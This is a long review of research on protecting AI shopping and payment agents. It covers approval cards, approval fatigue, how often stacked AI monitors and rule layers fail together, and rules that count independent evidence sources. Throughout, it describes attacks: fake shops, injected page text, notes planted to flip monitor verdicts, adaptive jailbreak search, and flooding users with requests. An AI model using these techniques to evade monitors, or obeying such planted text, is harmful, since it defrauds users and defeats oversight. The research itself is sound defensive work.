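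| Approval step | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Ordinary confirmation | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |
| Card without the marking of page text | 0% | 77% |

The ordinary confirmation was almost useless because it described the action in the page's own terms. The last row suggests that warning the model about untrusted text added little and that most of the protection came from code that read the real action.

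Both results depend on simulated approvers with fixed rules. The approver that read ordinary confirmations refused only if the description mentioned an alarming action outside the task. The approver that read cards refused every action the risk check had flagged. The 0% therefore shows that the system's code detected or stopped every attack in the test, but it doesn't measure how often a person would take the warning seriously. The researchers list a study with people as future work.

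The risk check would also flag ordinary purchases. In the camera example, the user set a limit of $900 but never specified a price of $849, so the published rule, applied literally, would flag the purchase even at an honest shop. An approver who refused every flagged action would buy almost nothing, and a person who saw the flag on nearly every order would soon learn to ignore it. The legitimate payment described in the paper avoided this problem because the user had authorized the exact sum.

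### Accurate requests and approval fatigue

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides some evidence about how people respond to accurate approval requests. The participants were US residents who didn't work in software, and they supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, while seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Every request described the action accurately and in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved.

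The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the others (96 of 238). The 40% doesn't measure how often they missed fraud, because participants might reasonably have wanted some of the unrequested actions. For example, 30 of the 34 approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call lowers the rate to 32%. The remaining approvals include 12 for $12 travel insurance that nobody had asked for.

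Participants in the experiment weren't spending their own money, and the session lasted about 11 minutes. Yan conducted the study alone and without a formal ethics review. Despite these weaknesses, the study provides evidence from real people, which the two studies of trusted displays lack. It suggests that accurate requests will stop fewer bad actions when the approver is a person than when the approver is simulated.

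People may also review permission requests less carefully as the requests become more frequent, which researchers call approval fatigue. Of the 16 people in the user study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. The developers therefore limited what "Always Allow" covers, so that a hasty click grants permission within a specific boundary rather than for everything a tool can do.

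*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports involving AI agents and files. In 80 of them, the users had turned on automatic approval, in some cases because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, including some of those 80, the request was uninformative. For instance, a request to run a setup script can show the exact command but not what the script does.

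Past approvals are a poor guide to what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that people may click "allow" repeatedly out of habit, tiredness or pressure to finish, so a product shouldn't treat those clicks as permission to stop asking.

An attacker who controls the agent can wear the user down by sending requests until they approve one. Kodathala and colleagues could measure protection against this in seven software frameworks for building agents, and none limited the number of requests within a run. The limits in their own system lowered the attack's success rate against a simulated approver from 100% to between 45% and 60%, which is still high.

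Asking for approval less often tires people less, but harmful actions can then go through without a question. In a simulation where each request made the next approval more likely, attacks succeeded 35% of the time when the agent asked about everything, 62% when it asked about nothing, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. In the last case, most of the successful attacks used actions that no longer triggered a question. These figures give only a rough idea of the trade-off because they depend on assumptions about how quickly people tire.

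Yan's experiment also shows that fewer requests don't necessarily lead to better decisions. Another 35 participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received about 11 requests instead of 18, because the rules allowed or blocked some actions automatically. Yet they approved 67% of the unrequested actions that still reached them. The comparison isn't fully randomized, because Yan recruited some of this group later and each person's rules determined which requests they saw. Choosing the rules may have made people more comfortable with what followed.

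Much of the evidence on approval fatigue comes from people who use programming agents, which request approval constantly. A shopping agent that asks once before each payment is much less tiring. The person approving an $849 camera is more likely to stop and read the request, so it matters more that the request contains useful information.

### A truthful display of a fake shop

A trusted display would correctly show that the agent is about to pay $849 to the camera shop's web address. If the user compared the display with their request, as Chrome's critic does with an action's metadata, the two would match.

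Even the ideal approver in the first study would accept this purchase every time, because the approver looks for a difference between what the user requested and what the agent will do. Kodathala and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful actions that the display describes truthfully. Their 3% figure and the 0% from Irshad and colleagues therefore apply to a different kind of deception.

The display still helps the person in one way, by removing the rating, the returns policy and the agent's confident summary, all of which made the shop sound safe. The person sees only a name or web address, which they may not recognize. That could be enough to expose a shop that imitates a well-known company. In the fake ALDI case, a display of the real payment destination would have shown an unfamiliar .shop address instead of ALDI's own. A person might notice this, but the cases of Bybit's signers and the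 people who accepted unrequested travel insurance show that they might not.

The fake camera shop uses its own invented name, so its address doesn't conflict with that name. A display that shows only a business name can be even less informative. The sample approval card for Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets agents make purchases, shows the payee under a name the merchant chooses. The signed payment is tied to a separate identifier, so the money can't go to a different merchant after approval. But two merchants can look the same on the card, and a new merchant can choose a reassuring name.

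The person could refuse because the shop is unfamiliar, but they would then refuse many honest shops too. To tell the difference, they need a fact about the seller that neither the page nor the pending payment contains, such as the result of checking the payee against independent records. Without one, the 94% approval rate in Yan's experiment for actions that the task required is probably the more relevant number, since this user asked to buy a camera.

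## What measurements show about stacked checks

Yan's approval rates for people and the earlier figures for blocklists and models each measure one kind of check alone, so they don't show how often a model, a blocklist and a person would all let the same fake shop through. A few researchers have measured how often stacked checks miss the same things, but they used commands and chatbot prompts instead of shops.

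### A formula for two layers

If two layers check the same actions, their joint miss rate depends only on their individual miss rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their misses, ρ (rho).

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the product that independence predicts, and the second corrects it for overlap. To find ρ, a researcher records a 1 for each bad action that a layer misses and a 0 for each one it catches, then correlates the two layers' records. A miss by one layer makes a miss by the other more likely if ρ is positive, less likely if ρ is negative, and neither if ρ is zero. ρ reaches 1 only when the layers miss exactly the same actions, which requires equal miss rates. If one layer misses 10% of bad actions and the other misses 50%, ρ can't exceed 0.33, even if the second layer misses everything the first one does.

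For two layers that each miss 10%, the formula becomes 1% + 9% × ρ. A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate, to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%. The product of the individual miss rates underestimates the joint rate by a larger factor when the layers are better. If each layer misses only 1%, a correlation of 0.1 makes the joint miss rate about 11 times the product. Misses can be correlated even if the layers share no code or training, since Eckhardt and Lee showed that correlation arises whenever some inputs are harder than others.

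With three or more layers, the correlations between pairs of layers don't determine how often all of them fail together, so testers have to count the bad actions that every layer misses.

### Rules and model judges on the same actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, made such counts for checks on AI agents' actions. The test set had 1,119 actions, mostly commands and code, each labeled with the correct verdict. For 560 of them, the correct verdict was to block the action, for example because it destroyed data or exposed passwords.

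One layer was a set of 174 rules, each pairing a text pattern with a fixed verdict. The other four were language models acting as judges, namely GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. All five layers judged the proposed action from its text. The table shows four of the pairs.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint rate if independent | Actual joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
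| Opus and Sonnet | 10.5%, 17.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Rules and Sonnet | 13.4%, 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Haiku missed 59 of the bad actions. Opus also missed 29 of those, or 49%, compared with its overall miss rate of 10.5%, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43. The rules missed only 7 of the 59 bad actions that Opus missed in total, or 12%, close to their usual rate.

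To compare stacks, Yang converts each stack's joint miss rate into "multiplication-equivalent layers," the number of independent layers that would produce that rate if each had the stack's typical miss rate, g. This typical rate is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates.

multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

Haiku and Opus have the same miss rate, so g is 0.105. The result is ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers, so the second judge added about a third of what an independent one would have. The other pairs of judges gave 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules plus any one judge gave 1.8 to 2.1.

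The score can be misleadingly high when the miss rates are very unequal. Yang also tried a crude list of 50 patterns that missed 86% of the bad actions. Paired with a judge, the list would score at least 1.8 even if it caught nothing the judge missed, because its high miss rate raises the typical rate. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible score beside each result. For the rules paired with Opus, the lowest possible score was 1.06 and the actual score was 2.06.

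Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Pairing a DeepSeek model with each of the other judges gave 1.3 to 1.4 layers, about the same as pairing two Claude models.

A layer's own accuracy was also a poor guide to what it added. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a person as misses. But the pack caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed, because nearly all its new catches were actions that every judge had also caught. The original rules caught 17 to 28 bad actions that a panel had missed, depending on which judges were on it, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13.

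Yang's rules and judges mostly missed different actions even though they shared a text, while the checks in the camera shop example fail together because they rely on the same page. One likely reason for the difference is that Yang's text usually contained evidence of the danger. A command that deletes a database is dangerous because of what it does, so a pattern can match its wording and a model can recognize its meaning. An order for an $849 camera from a fake shop contains no such evidence, so neither method can detect the problem.

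### How far the result for rules extends

A layer can fail independently of its partner and still be weak. The standard rules don't cover cloud accounts, software pipelines and similar systems, and they missed 52.9% of 87 bad actions involving them. They missed about 6% on the other two sets of actions, one of which their developers had used for tuning. Even if two layers fail independently, one that misses 53% lets through about half of what the other misses.

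Yang doesn't claim to have shown independence. The correlations between the rules and the judges were near zero, but a moderate association could have gone unnoticed because there were so few joint misses. Before collecting the final data, Yang set a limit on how much association would still count as independence. None of the four pairs met it, and three couldn't have met it even with no association, because the data were too sparse.

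In a further test on 558 risky shell commands from another research team, every layer missed most of them. The rules and the judges overlapped much more in what they missed than in the earlier test, about midway between independence and complete overlap. Much of that overlap came from commands hard for every layer.

The study also used a fixed collection of actions, and nobody was trying to get past the layers. An attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them, then look for wording that also gets past the judge. Yang warns against treating a score near 2 as protection from someone looking for actions that both layers miss.

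### How to score a referral to a person

Yang's layers could also return "review," which refers the action to a person. A referral is a catch if the person stops the action and a miss if the person approves it. The study had no human reviewers, so Yang scored the referrals both ways. The joint miss rates in the table count every referral as a catch.

For some pairs, it makes little difference whether referrals count as catches or misses. Counting them as misses raised the joint miss rate of Haiku and Opus from 5.2% to 6.3% and left the joint rate of the rules and Opus at 1.3%. But GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 bad actions, far more than any other layer. Counting its referrals as misses raised its own miss rate from 1.4% to 9.8% and its joint miss rate with Haiku from 1.1% to 5.5%. Five of the study's conclusions changed with the scoring rule, and in each case GPT-5.5 looked better when referrals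 counted as catches.

A working system's effective miss rate lies between the two scores and depends on the human reviewer. In Yan's experiment, people approved 40% of the actions that went beyond their assigned tasks and 94% of the actions that the task required. If a reviewer approved 40% of the bad actions that GPT-5.5 referred, GPT-5.5's effective miss rate would be about 4.8%. If the reviewer approved 94% of them, it would be 9.3%, almost as high as if nobody had reviewed them.

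A referral might make a person more careful than these rates suggest if it includes the judge's reason for concern, but it probably won't if the person sees only the agent's description of a sensible purchase. A comparison of judges for a shopping agent should therefore include how often each one refers a purchase as well as how often it is wrong, since a judge that referred every purchase would get a perfect score under the generous rule.

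### Three questions about failing together

Yang compared layers on identical inputs. An attacker who adapts creates a different input for each layer, so "these layers fail together" can then mean more than one thing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) separate three quantities in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. They studied jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot do something it should refuse, but the distinction applies equally to scammers.

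| Quantity | What the attacker does | The question for a fake camera shop |
|---|---|---|
| Same goals reachable past each layer | Makes a separate attack for each layer | Could a scammer build one shop that fools the model and another that evades the blocklist? |
| Failure on the same input | Sends one attack to both layers | Does one particular shop get past both? |
| Success against the whole stack | Designs an attack for the assembled system | How often can a scammer who works against all the layers get paid? |

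The first quantity can be high while the second is low. A polished new shop might fool the model but use an address that is already on the blocklist. A page on a hacked florist's site might evade the blocklist, but the model might notice that a florist is selling cameras. A scammer can beat either layer with one of these pages, but neither page beats both. The reverse can also happen, if the attacks that succeed against the two layers serve different goals but each attack also gets past the other layer.

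The third quantity can't be calculated from either of the other two. An attack on the whole stack has to get past every layer at once, which may be much harder than getting past them one at a time. But layers can also interfere with one another. If one layer rewrites a prompt, for example, the next layer checks a different prompt than it would have checked alone.

The three quantities are easy to confuse. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that an earlier version of their paper measured the first and described it as the second. The formula for two layers applies only to the second, because both layers must receive the same input.

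### Seven safeguards against an adaptive attacker

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. Two safeguards checked the prompt's text for unusual features, and two looked for signs of harm in the model's internal activity. The fifth was a separate guard model that classified prompts and responses as safe or harmful. The sixth added an instruction to refuse harmful requests, and the seventh took a majority vote over responses to slightly scrambled copies of the prompt. The researchers chose a weakly protected model because they couldn't study joint failures if the attacks rarely succeeded.

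The attacker had 100 harmful goals and knew which safeguard it faced. A search program combined persuasive sentences, kept the prompts that worked best and varied them over 30 rounds. With no safeguard, the attack succeeded on 74% of the goals. The guard model cut this rate to 3%, and the voting method cut it to 65%. The other five safeguards made no clear difference.

For the first quantity, the researchers compared which goals the attacker reached despite each safeguard. Excluding pairs that involved the guard model, the correlations between safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because repeated runs of the same attack with no safeguard correlated with one another at an average of 0.62. The highest correlation between two safeguards was only 0.026 above that average, while the three estimates that were averaged differed by as much as 0.094.

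The paper's main negative result is that no pair of safeguards failed together measurably more often than two undefended runs of the attack did. The failures did overlap, but the experiment did not show that the safeguards caused the overlap. Most of it came from some goals being easier for the attack to achieve than others. Adjusting for how often the attack succeeded on each goal against the undefended model removed 71% of the average correlation.

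To measure the second quantity, the researchers tested every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts. Two safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked a single prompt, so their results were identical to those of the undefended model. A correlation that high would normally suggest a shared blind spot, so a study of shopping checks should likewise include a run with no checks to distinguish layers that do nothing from layers with a common weakness.

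The researchers combined the six safeguards other than the guard model, and the stack protected less well than the separate tests suggested. The attacker had beaten all six separately on 47.3% of the goals, but succeeded against the combined stack on 57.3%. The best single safeguard of the six had allowed 64.7%, so adding the other five lowered the attacker's success by only about 7 percentage points. None of the four pairs the researchers tested did better than its stronger member alone.

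The full stack of seven safeguards allowed 2.3%, but the guard model alone had allowed 3.0%, so the other six may have added no protection, though they did add false rejections. The undefended model had refused 8% of a set of harmless requests. At least one of the seven safeguards had refused 60% of them when tested alone, and the full stack refused 83%.

The guard model's 3% failure rate applied to only one kind of attack. When another language model rewrote the prompts based on the replies, 19% of attacks got past the guard model, even though this attacker made only a thirtieth as many attempts. The attacker could rephrase a request so that the guard model classified it as harmless, much as a convincing fake shop does.

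A repeat on the more cautious Llama 2 produced too few successful attacks to settle the question about pairs, but the full six-layer stack again did worse than the separate tests suggested (6.3% against 1.3%). These results come from jailbreaks of small 2023 chatbots, so they are a poor guide to how current shopping agents handle false claims about a seller. The lesson about testing probably still applies. A scammer can often use the same commercial agent as the victim and revise a shop until the agent buys from it, so the separate miss rates may not predict how well the checks work together against the final version.

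### Shared mistakes across language models

Yang's model judges overlapped even when they came from different companies, which is consistent with broader research on language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so choosing among them at random would have produced agreement a third of the time. On a larger leaderboard, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

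Models from the same company agreed more often. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and designs. Upgrading both the agent and its reviewer could therefore reduce the number of mistakes but make the two more likely to share those that remain.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and found the same trend among 130 models. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions because both are usually right. The paper's measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone and accounts for each model's confidence in each answer. A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent models would.

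Researchers also tested whether similarity between models affects how they judge each other. Nine models judged whether answers from 39 models were correct, without seeing the right answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model above a more accurate Llama model. Google built both Chrome's planning model and its critic with Gemini, so the critic may be too lenient with the planner, although nobody has measured this.

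A designer of stacked checks needs to know how often two checks are wrong at the same time. Measuring how often they agree on wrong answers is less useful, because a check that only approves or refuses can be wrong about a bad purchase only by approving it. Kohli (2026) measured simultaneous errors more directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral toward another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer.

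Each of the nine judges was wrong on 28% to 36% of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item, but this happened on 51. Kohli calculates that the nine judges provided as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered this number to 1.9, because the best judges tended to be wrong on the same items. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Samples of ten human answers were worth four to six independent votes, so people's errors seem to overlap less than models' do. However, those people had read the sentences themselves, not a model's summary of them.

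Some of Kohli's judges, including GPT-4o, are now old. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. They scored how often two models gave the same wrong answer, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. They also measured how similarly two models write by checking how well a file-compression program could shrink their texts together, since the program can reuse shared patterns. The shared-error score averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Choosing models that write differently might reduce shared failures, but even the most different pairs shared more wrong answers than chance would predict. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether a panel chosen this way works better.

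Models' errors also overlap on specialized tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so letting any model veto a purchase might stop more bad purchases than a vote, but it would also block every good purchase that any one of them mistakenly rejected. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

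By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. It compared the size of each model's deviations from task to task rather than counting shared errors, but the result suggests that some pairs of models may be much more independent than others.

Researchers also disagree about how much agreement between models is too much. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the answer can change drastically depending on the models chosen and the baseline, for instance whether the baseline allows for some questions being harder. This matters less for measuring what a stack of checks lets through than for explaining why models agree. If a fake shop fools both models, the user loses the same $849 whether the cause is shared training or a difficult page.

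### The missing test of all three layers

None of these studies tested a model, a reputation check and a person on the same web pages. Yang tested layers that read commands, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested layers that protected a chatbot, and the studies of shared mistakes mostly used exam-style questions. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) comes closer to shopping, with models that check payments against different sources, but it doesn't cover web pages.

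Wu and colleagues tested models and Kaur and colleagues tested security tools on different scam sites, so their results don't show how strongly a model's failures correlate with a blocklist's. That correlation could be lower than the one between two models, because a blocklist uses information that isn't on the page.

The person would be the hardest layer to add. Volunteers would have to judge the fake shops that had already fooled the model and escaped the blocklist, rather than a random selection, using the same approval request that the agent would show them.

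## Giving each check a different source of evidence

A test on fake shops taken from the web would show how often the current layers miss the same ones. Designers can also try to reduce this overlap by giving each layer evidence that a scammer would have to fake separately. Accountants have long done this, for example by matching an invoice against the purchase order and the delivery record. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (October 2026), the independent researcher Luca Zanolini tested the idea on AI models that check payments to suppliers.

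### Twelve monitors and three sources

In the experiment, an AI agent proposes to pay a supplier's invoice, and several monitors check the payment first. A monitor is a model, a rule engine or a person that gives a verdict on a proposed action before it runs. A rule engine is ordinary code that compares fields, such as an account number, with a record, so persuasive wording can't change its verdict.

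The user's request names the supplier but not the bank account or the amount. The invoice email, the company's own record of the supplier, and the supplier's web portal each contain both. Zanolini paired each of four small models from different companies (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B, and Gemma 4 E4B) with each source, making twelve monitors. Each monitor read only one source, along with the request, the payment details, and a short justification from the agent.

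Each attack was designed either to get a fraudulent payment approved or to get a correct one blocked. Some changed a source by replacing the account or amount, or by adding a false notice. Others put a persuasive note in the agent's justification, where all twelve monitors would read it.

Zanolini repeated each attack on 20 payments in a pilot study and on 40 in a larger one. An attack's fooled set consists of the monitors that gave the wrong verdict on at least half of those payments. For example, if a forged invoice leads all four invoice readers to approve frauds while the other eight monitors reject them, the fooled set is those four. Unlike a correlation, which describes two monitors at a time, a fooled set shows a whole group that one attack can defeat.

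In the pilot, the fooled sets for fraud looked very different from those for blocking. Because Zanolini noticed this only after seeing the data, the larger study tested it on new payments and new attacks, with predictions written before the first model call.

### Which monitors approved frauds

The largest groups of monitors that approved frauds were the three whose members shared a source: the four invoice readers, the four readers of the company's record and the four portal readers. On 99.9% of the 3,120 fraudulent payments in the larger study, any monitors that wrongly approved the payment had all read the same source.

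Part of this result follows from the design, since a forged invoice can't mislead a monitor that never reads the invoice. The more informative finding is that attackers almost never got a fraud approved through the agent's justification, the only route to all twelve monitors. In the pilot, notes placed in the justification got one approval in 4,320 verdicts. The attacker in the larger study could also measure how close most of the monitors were to approving, but its best note succeeded on only 8.3% of the frauds used to develop it.

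Zanolini then replayed a sample of the pilot's attacks on larger models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V3.2, without fixing predictions in advance. As in the pilot, when a source contained the attacker's account or amount, the copies of a model that read that source approved the fraud and the other copies did not. Opus, Astra and Argon never approved a fraud because of a false notice that the supplier's account had changed, while DeepSeek-V3.2 approved 22 of 52. A stronger model may therefore disregard a suspicious claim, but it cannot recognize a well-forged record from the record alone.

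Zanolini also found that, across the 66 pairs of monitors in the larger study, reading the same source predicted joint failure far better than belonging to the same model family. The rank correlations with joint failure were 0.70 and 0.01, where 1 is a perfect match between two rankings and 0 is no relationship. The errors that a pair shared when nobody was attacking didn't predict joint failure either (−0.11), perhaps because the monitors made so few of them.

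The earlier comparisons, in which language models from the same company tended to share wrong answers, don't contradict this. All the models read the same questions, so the comparisons couldn't show whether different evidence would matter.

### Notes that blocked correct payments

Blocking a correct payment was much easier. Zanolini wrote 38 notes and aimed each note at one or two model families. All 38 notes made Ministral reject at least half of the correct payments they targeted. Seventeen did the same to Qwen, nine to Llama and none to Gemma, and the family a note was aimed at made little difference. The largest sets of fooled monitors contained eight to ten of the twelve and included monitors that read each source of evidence.

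Resistance varied across models but didn't depend on size. Gemma was the smallest of the four and the hardest to fool, while DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected 45% of correct payments when it read notes written against the small models. Opus and Astra ignored all the replayed notes, and Argon wrongly blocked one payment. Another model then rewrote notes over many rounds to target Opus, but Opus made no errors in the 640 resulting verdicts on new payments.

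Hiding the justification from a copy of the twelve monitors almost eliminated the problem, and no note then raised a model's rejection rate more than 5 percentage points above its usual error rate. The checks did better without the agent's own explanation, as on a trusted display.

### Counting sources instead of votes

Since fraud reaches only the monitors that read one source, Zanolini proposes requiring that the monitors approving a payment have read at least two sources between them. An attacker who corrupts one source can get approval from every monitor that read it, but still needs approval from a monitor that read a different source.

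This differs from a majority vote. Suppose five models check a payment. Models A, B and C read the invoice, D reads the company's record and E reads the portal. On Monday an attacker forges the invoice for a fraudulent payment. On Tuesday the payment is correct, but a planted note causes A, B and E to reject it.

| | Monday: fraud with a forged invoice | Tuesday: correct payment with a planted note |
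|---|---|---|
| A (invoice) | Approves | Rejects |
| B (invoice) | Approves | Rejects |
| C (invoice) | Approves | Approves |
| D (company record) | Rejects | Approves |
| E (portal) | Rejects | Rejects |
| Majority vote | 3 of 5, pays the fraud | 2 of 5, blocks the payment |
| Two-source rule | Only the invoice, refuses | Invoice and company record, pays |

The majority vote is wrong on both days. Raising the threshold to four votes would stop the fraud but still block the correct payment, and lowering it to two would let both through. No threshold works because the fraud gets more votes than the correct payment. The two-source rule gets both right because it doesn't depend on how many models agree about the invoice.

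To compare the rules fairly, Zanolini tuned each kind of rule on half of the attacks to approve at most 1% of frauds, then tested it on the other half. The two-source rule needed no tuning.

| Rule | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| At least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Best vote (weighted by each monitor's accuracy) | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| At least 5 of 12 approvals | 0.1% | 33.2% |
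| Majority | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| All twelve must approve | 0.0% | 99.3% |

Most of the correct payments in this test were under attack, so every rule would block fewer correct payments in ordinary use. Still, the last row matters for shopping agents, because any one of their layers can usually block a payment. Adding easily manipulated models to those layers gives an attacker more ways to stop legitimate purchases.

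Counting sources works better than counting votes only when notes can change some monitors' decisions but not others'. When Opus and Astra were the only models, every rule that required two of the three sources made no errors on the held-out attacks, whether it counted sources or votes. Requiring all three sources blocked 31% of correct payments, because forged details in one source make its reader reject even a correct payment.

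In one test, Opus was also cautious about invoices containing a line that looked like a trace of tampering but gave no instruction. It rejected 30% of these payments even though it noted that all the details matched, while Astra, Argon and DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected none. Since the line was only in the invoice, the rule would still have let the payment through if the readers of the other two sources approved it.

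The rule fails when a forged source deceives its own readers and a reader of another source approves the payment by mistake. Requiring two approvals from readers of other sources stopped the remaining 0.1% of frauds, but it raised the share of correct payments that were blocked from 0.9% to 13.2%.

### The prediction that failed

Under the two-source rule, a blocking attack stops payment of a correct invoice if all the monitors that still approve it rely on a single source. Zanolini predicted that no attack would do this to the twelve monitors, but one note, developed against Gemma, fooled ten of them. The two that still approved were Qwen and Gemma, both reading the invoice.

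An attack could lead ten of the twelve monitors to reject a correct payment while the other two approved it. A forged invoice could lead the same two to approve a fraudulent payment while the other ten rejected it. The verdicts would be identical in both cases, so any rule for combining them must get one case wrong. The two attacks don't have to happen together, because the rule must handle either one. Zanolini had decided beforehand that this outcome would count as a negative result for the twelve monitors, and reports it as one.

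Zanolini fixed the problem with a planned addition, a thirteenth monitor. This was a rule engine that compared the payment's fields with the company's record. The note did not affect the rule engine, so the remaining approvers now covered two sources and the payment went through. With the rule engine included, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments and the best vote blocked 5.8%.

Counting sources also makes better use of the rule engine than a vote would. Twelve models can easily outvote the rule engine, but under the two-source rule its approval supplies one of the two sources that a correct payment needs.

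One rule engine isn't always enough. Suppose it checks the company's record, while one model checks the invoice and another checks the portal. Only the rule engine approves if a note causes both models to reject a correct payment, or if someone forges the company's record to support a fraud, so the votes can't distinguish the two cases. Replacing the portal model with a second rule engine would fix this, because a note could then remove only one of the three approvals. If an attacker can forge one record and mislead every model on the same payment, the design needs three rule engines on three independent records.

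Zanolini acknowledges that the models would then be unnecessary, but they remain useful because many sources aren't structured records. Finding the amount in an email or on a web page requires interpreting the text, and a rule engine can't judge whether a matching payment is a duplicate.

### From suppliers to shops

All these results come from one synthetic task with fictional suppliers, designed so that the three sources were independent. An attacker who corrupts two of the sources defeats the rule. Each zero applies only to the attacks that Zanolini tried, including about $76 worth of automated search against Opus.

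The experiment also assumes that the payment is legitimate. The monitors check whether the payment matches the request and the records, and the company has a record of this supplier because someone there once decided to deal with it. A person buying from an unfamiliar shop has no such record. Their agent might read the product page, the terms and the order confirmation and find that all three agree, but the shop's operator wrote them all, so they count as one source under Zanolini's rule.

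### Counting the parties an attacker must corrupt

It can be hard to tell whether two documents count as one source or two when one has partly copied the other. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) offer a precise way to count in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*. For each piece of evidence, they list every party whose corruption would be enough to falsify or remove it. They then look for the smallest group that includes at least one party from every list. The size of that group is the number of parties an attacker must corrupt to falsify or remove all the evidence.

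The paper's example is a sanctions list. Suppose the United Nations puts a company under sanctions, and two countries copy the entry into their own lists. Corrupting the UN entry would affect all three lists, so the count is one. If a third country investigates the company itself and adds it independently, the count rises to two because the attacker needs to corrupt two parties.

The same method works for a claim that the camera shop is an authorized dealer.

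| Evidence | Any one of these parties could falsify it |
|---|---|
| Badge on the shop's page | The shop |
| Listing on a comparison site that copies the shop's description | The shop, the comparison site |
| Blog post based on that listing | The shop, the comparison site, the blogger |
| The manufacturer's own list of dealers | The manufacturer |

The first three items give a count of one because the shop appears in every row. The manufacturer's list raises the count to two, and more blog posts based on the same listing would not change it.

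A dishonest party can produce several original documents, so counting documents by origin isn't quite enough. Pandey and colleagues therefore give each party one vote, however many records it issues. In their tests, a version that counted original records could approve a false value when one corrupted party issued two.

The number of independent parties determines what a check can safely do. With two parties, one of them corrupt, the check can detect a disagreement but can't determine which party is right, so it has to refuse the payment. With three parties, one of them corrupt, two still report the true value and only one reports a false value, so the payment can go ahead with the correct details. In general, to pay correctly despite k corrupt parties, the check needs at least 2k + 1 independent parties in total, such as five when two are corrupt.

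Pandey and colleagues built a program that applies these rules and tested it with five models. Each model had to assemble a payment from five documents, one of which often contained a planted instruction. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the instruction every time they read the corrupted document by itself, and when they read all five documents together, they proposed the attacker's payment in 72% to 100% of attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted the attacks. The program had the model read each document separately and then compared the answers in code. It approved no wrong payments with any model, and it wrongly refused at most about 4% of payments when there was no attack.

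The attacker in these trials controlled only one of five documents. The operator of the fake camera shop would control every document the agent had read, and those documents would all agree.

### Copies that look like confirmation

An agent that searches the web for opinions about a shop will often find several pages that repeat one original. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) calls this false corroboration and allows two pieces of evidence to support each other only if they share no original source.

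Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, measured how misleading such copies can be. A language model wrote reports on synthetic documents, and a program combined them into an estimate with a range of uncertainty, treating every report as independent. The range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report on one document, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same document, because each repetition narrowed the range without adding evidence. The problem disappeared when Bara kept the number of reports fixed but drew them from up to 16 independent documents.

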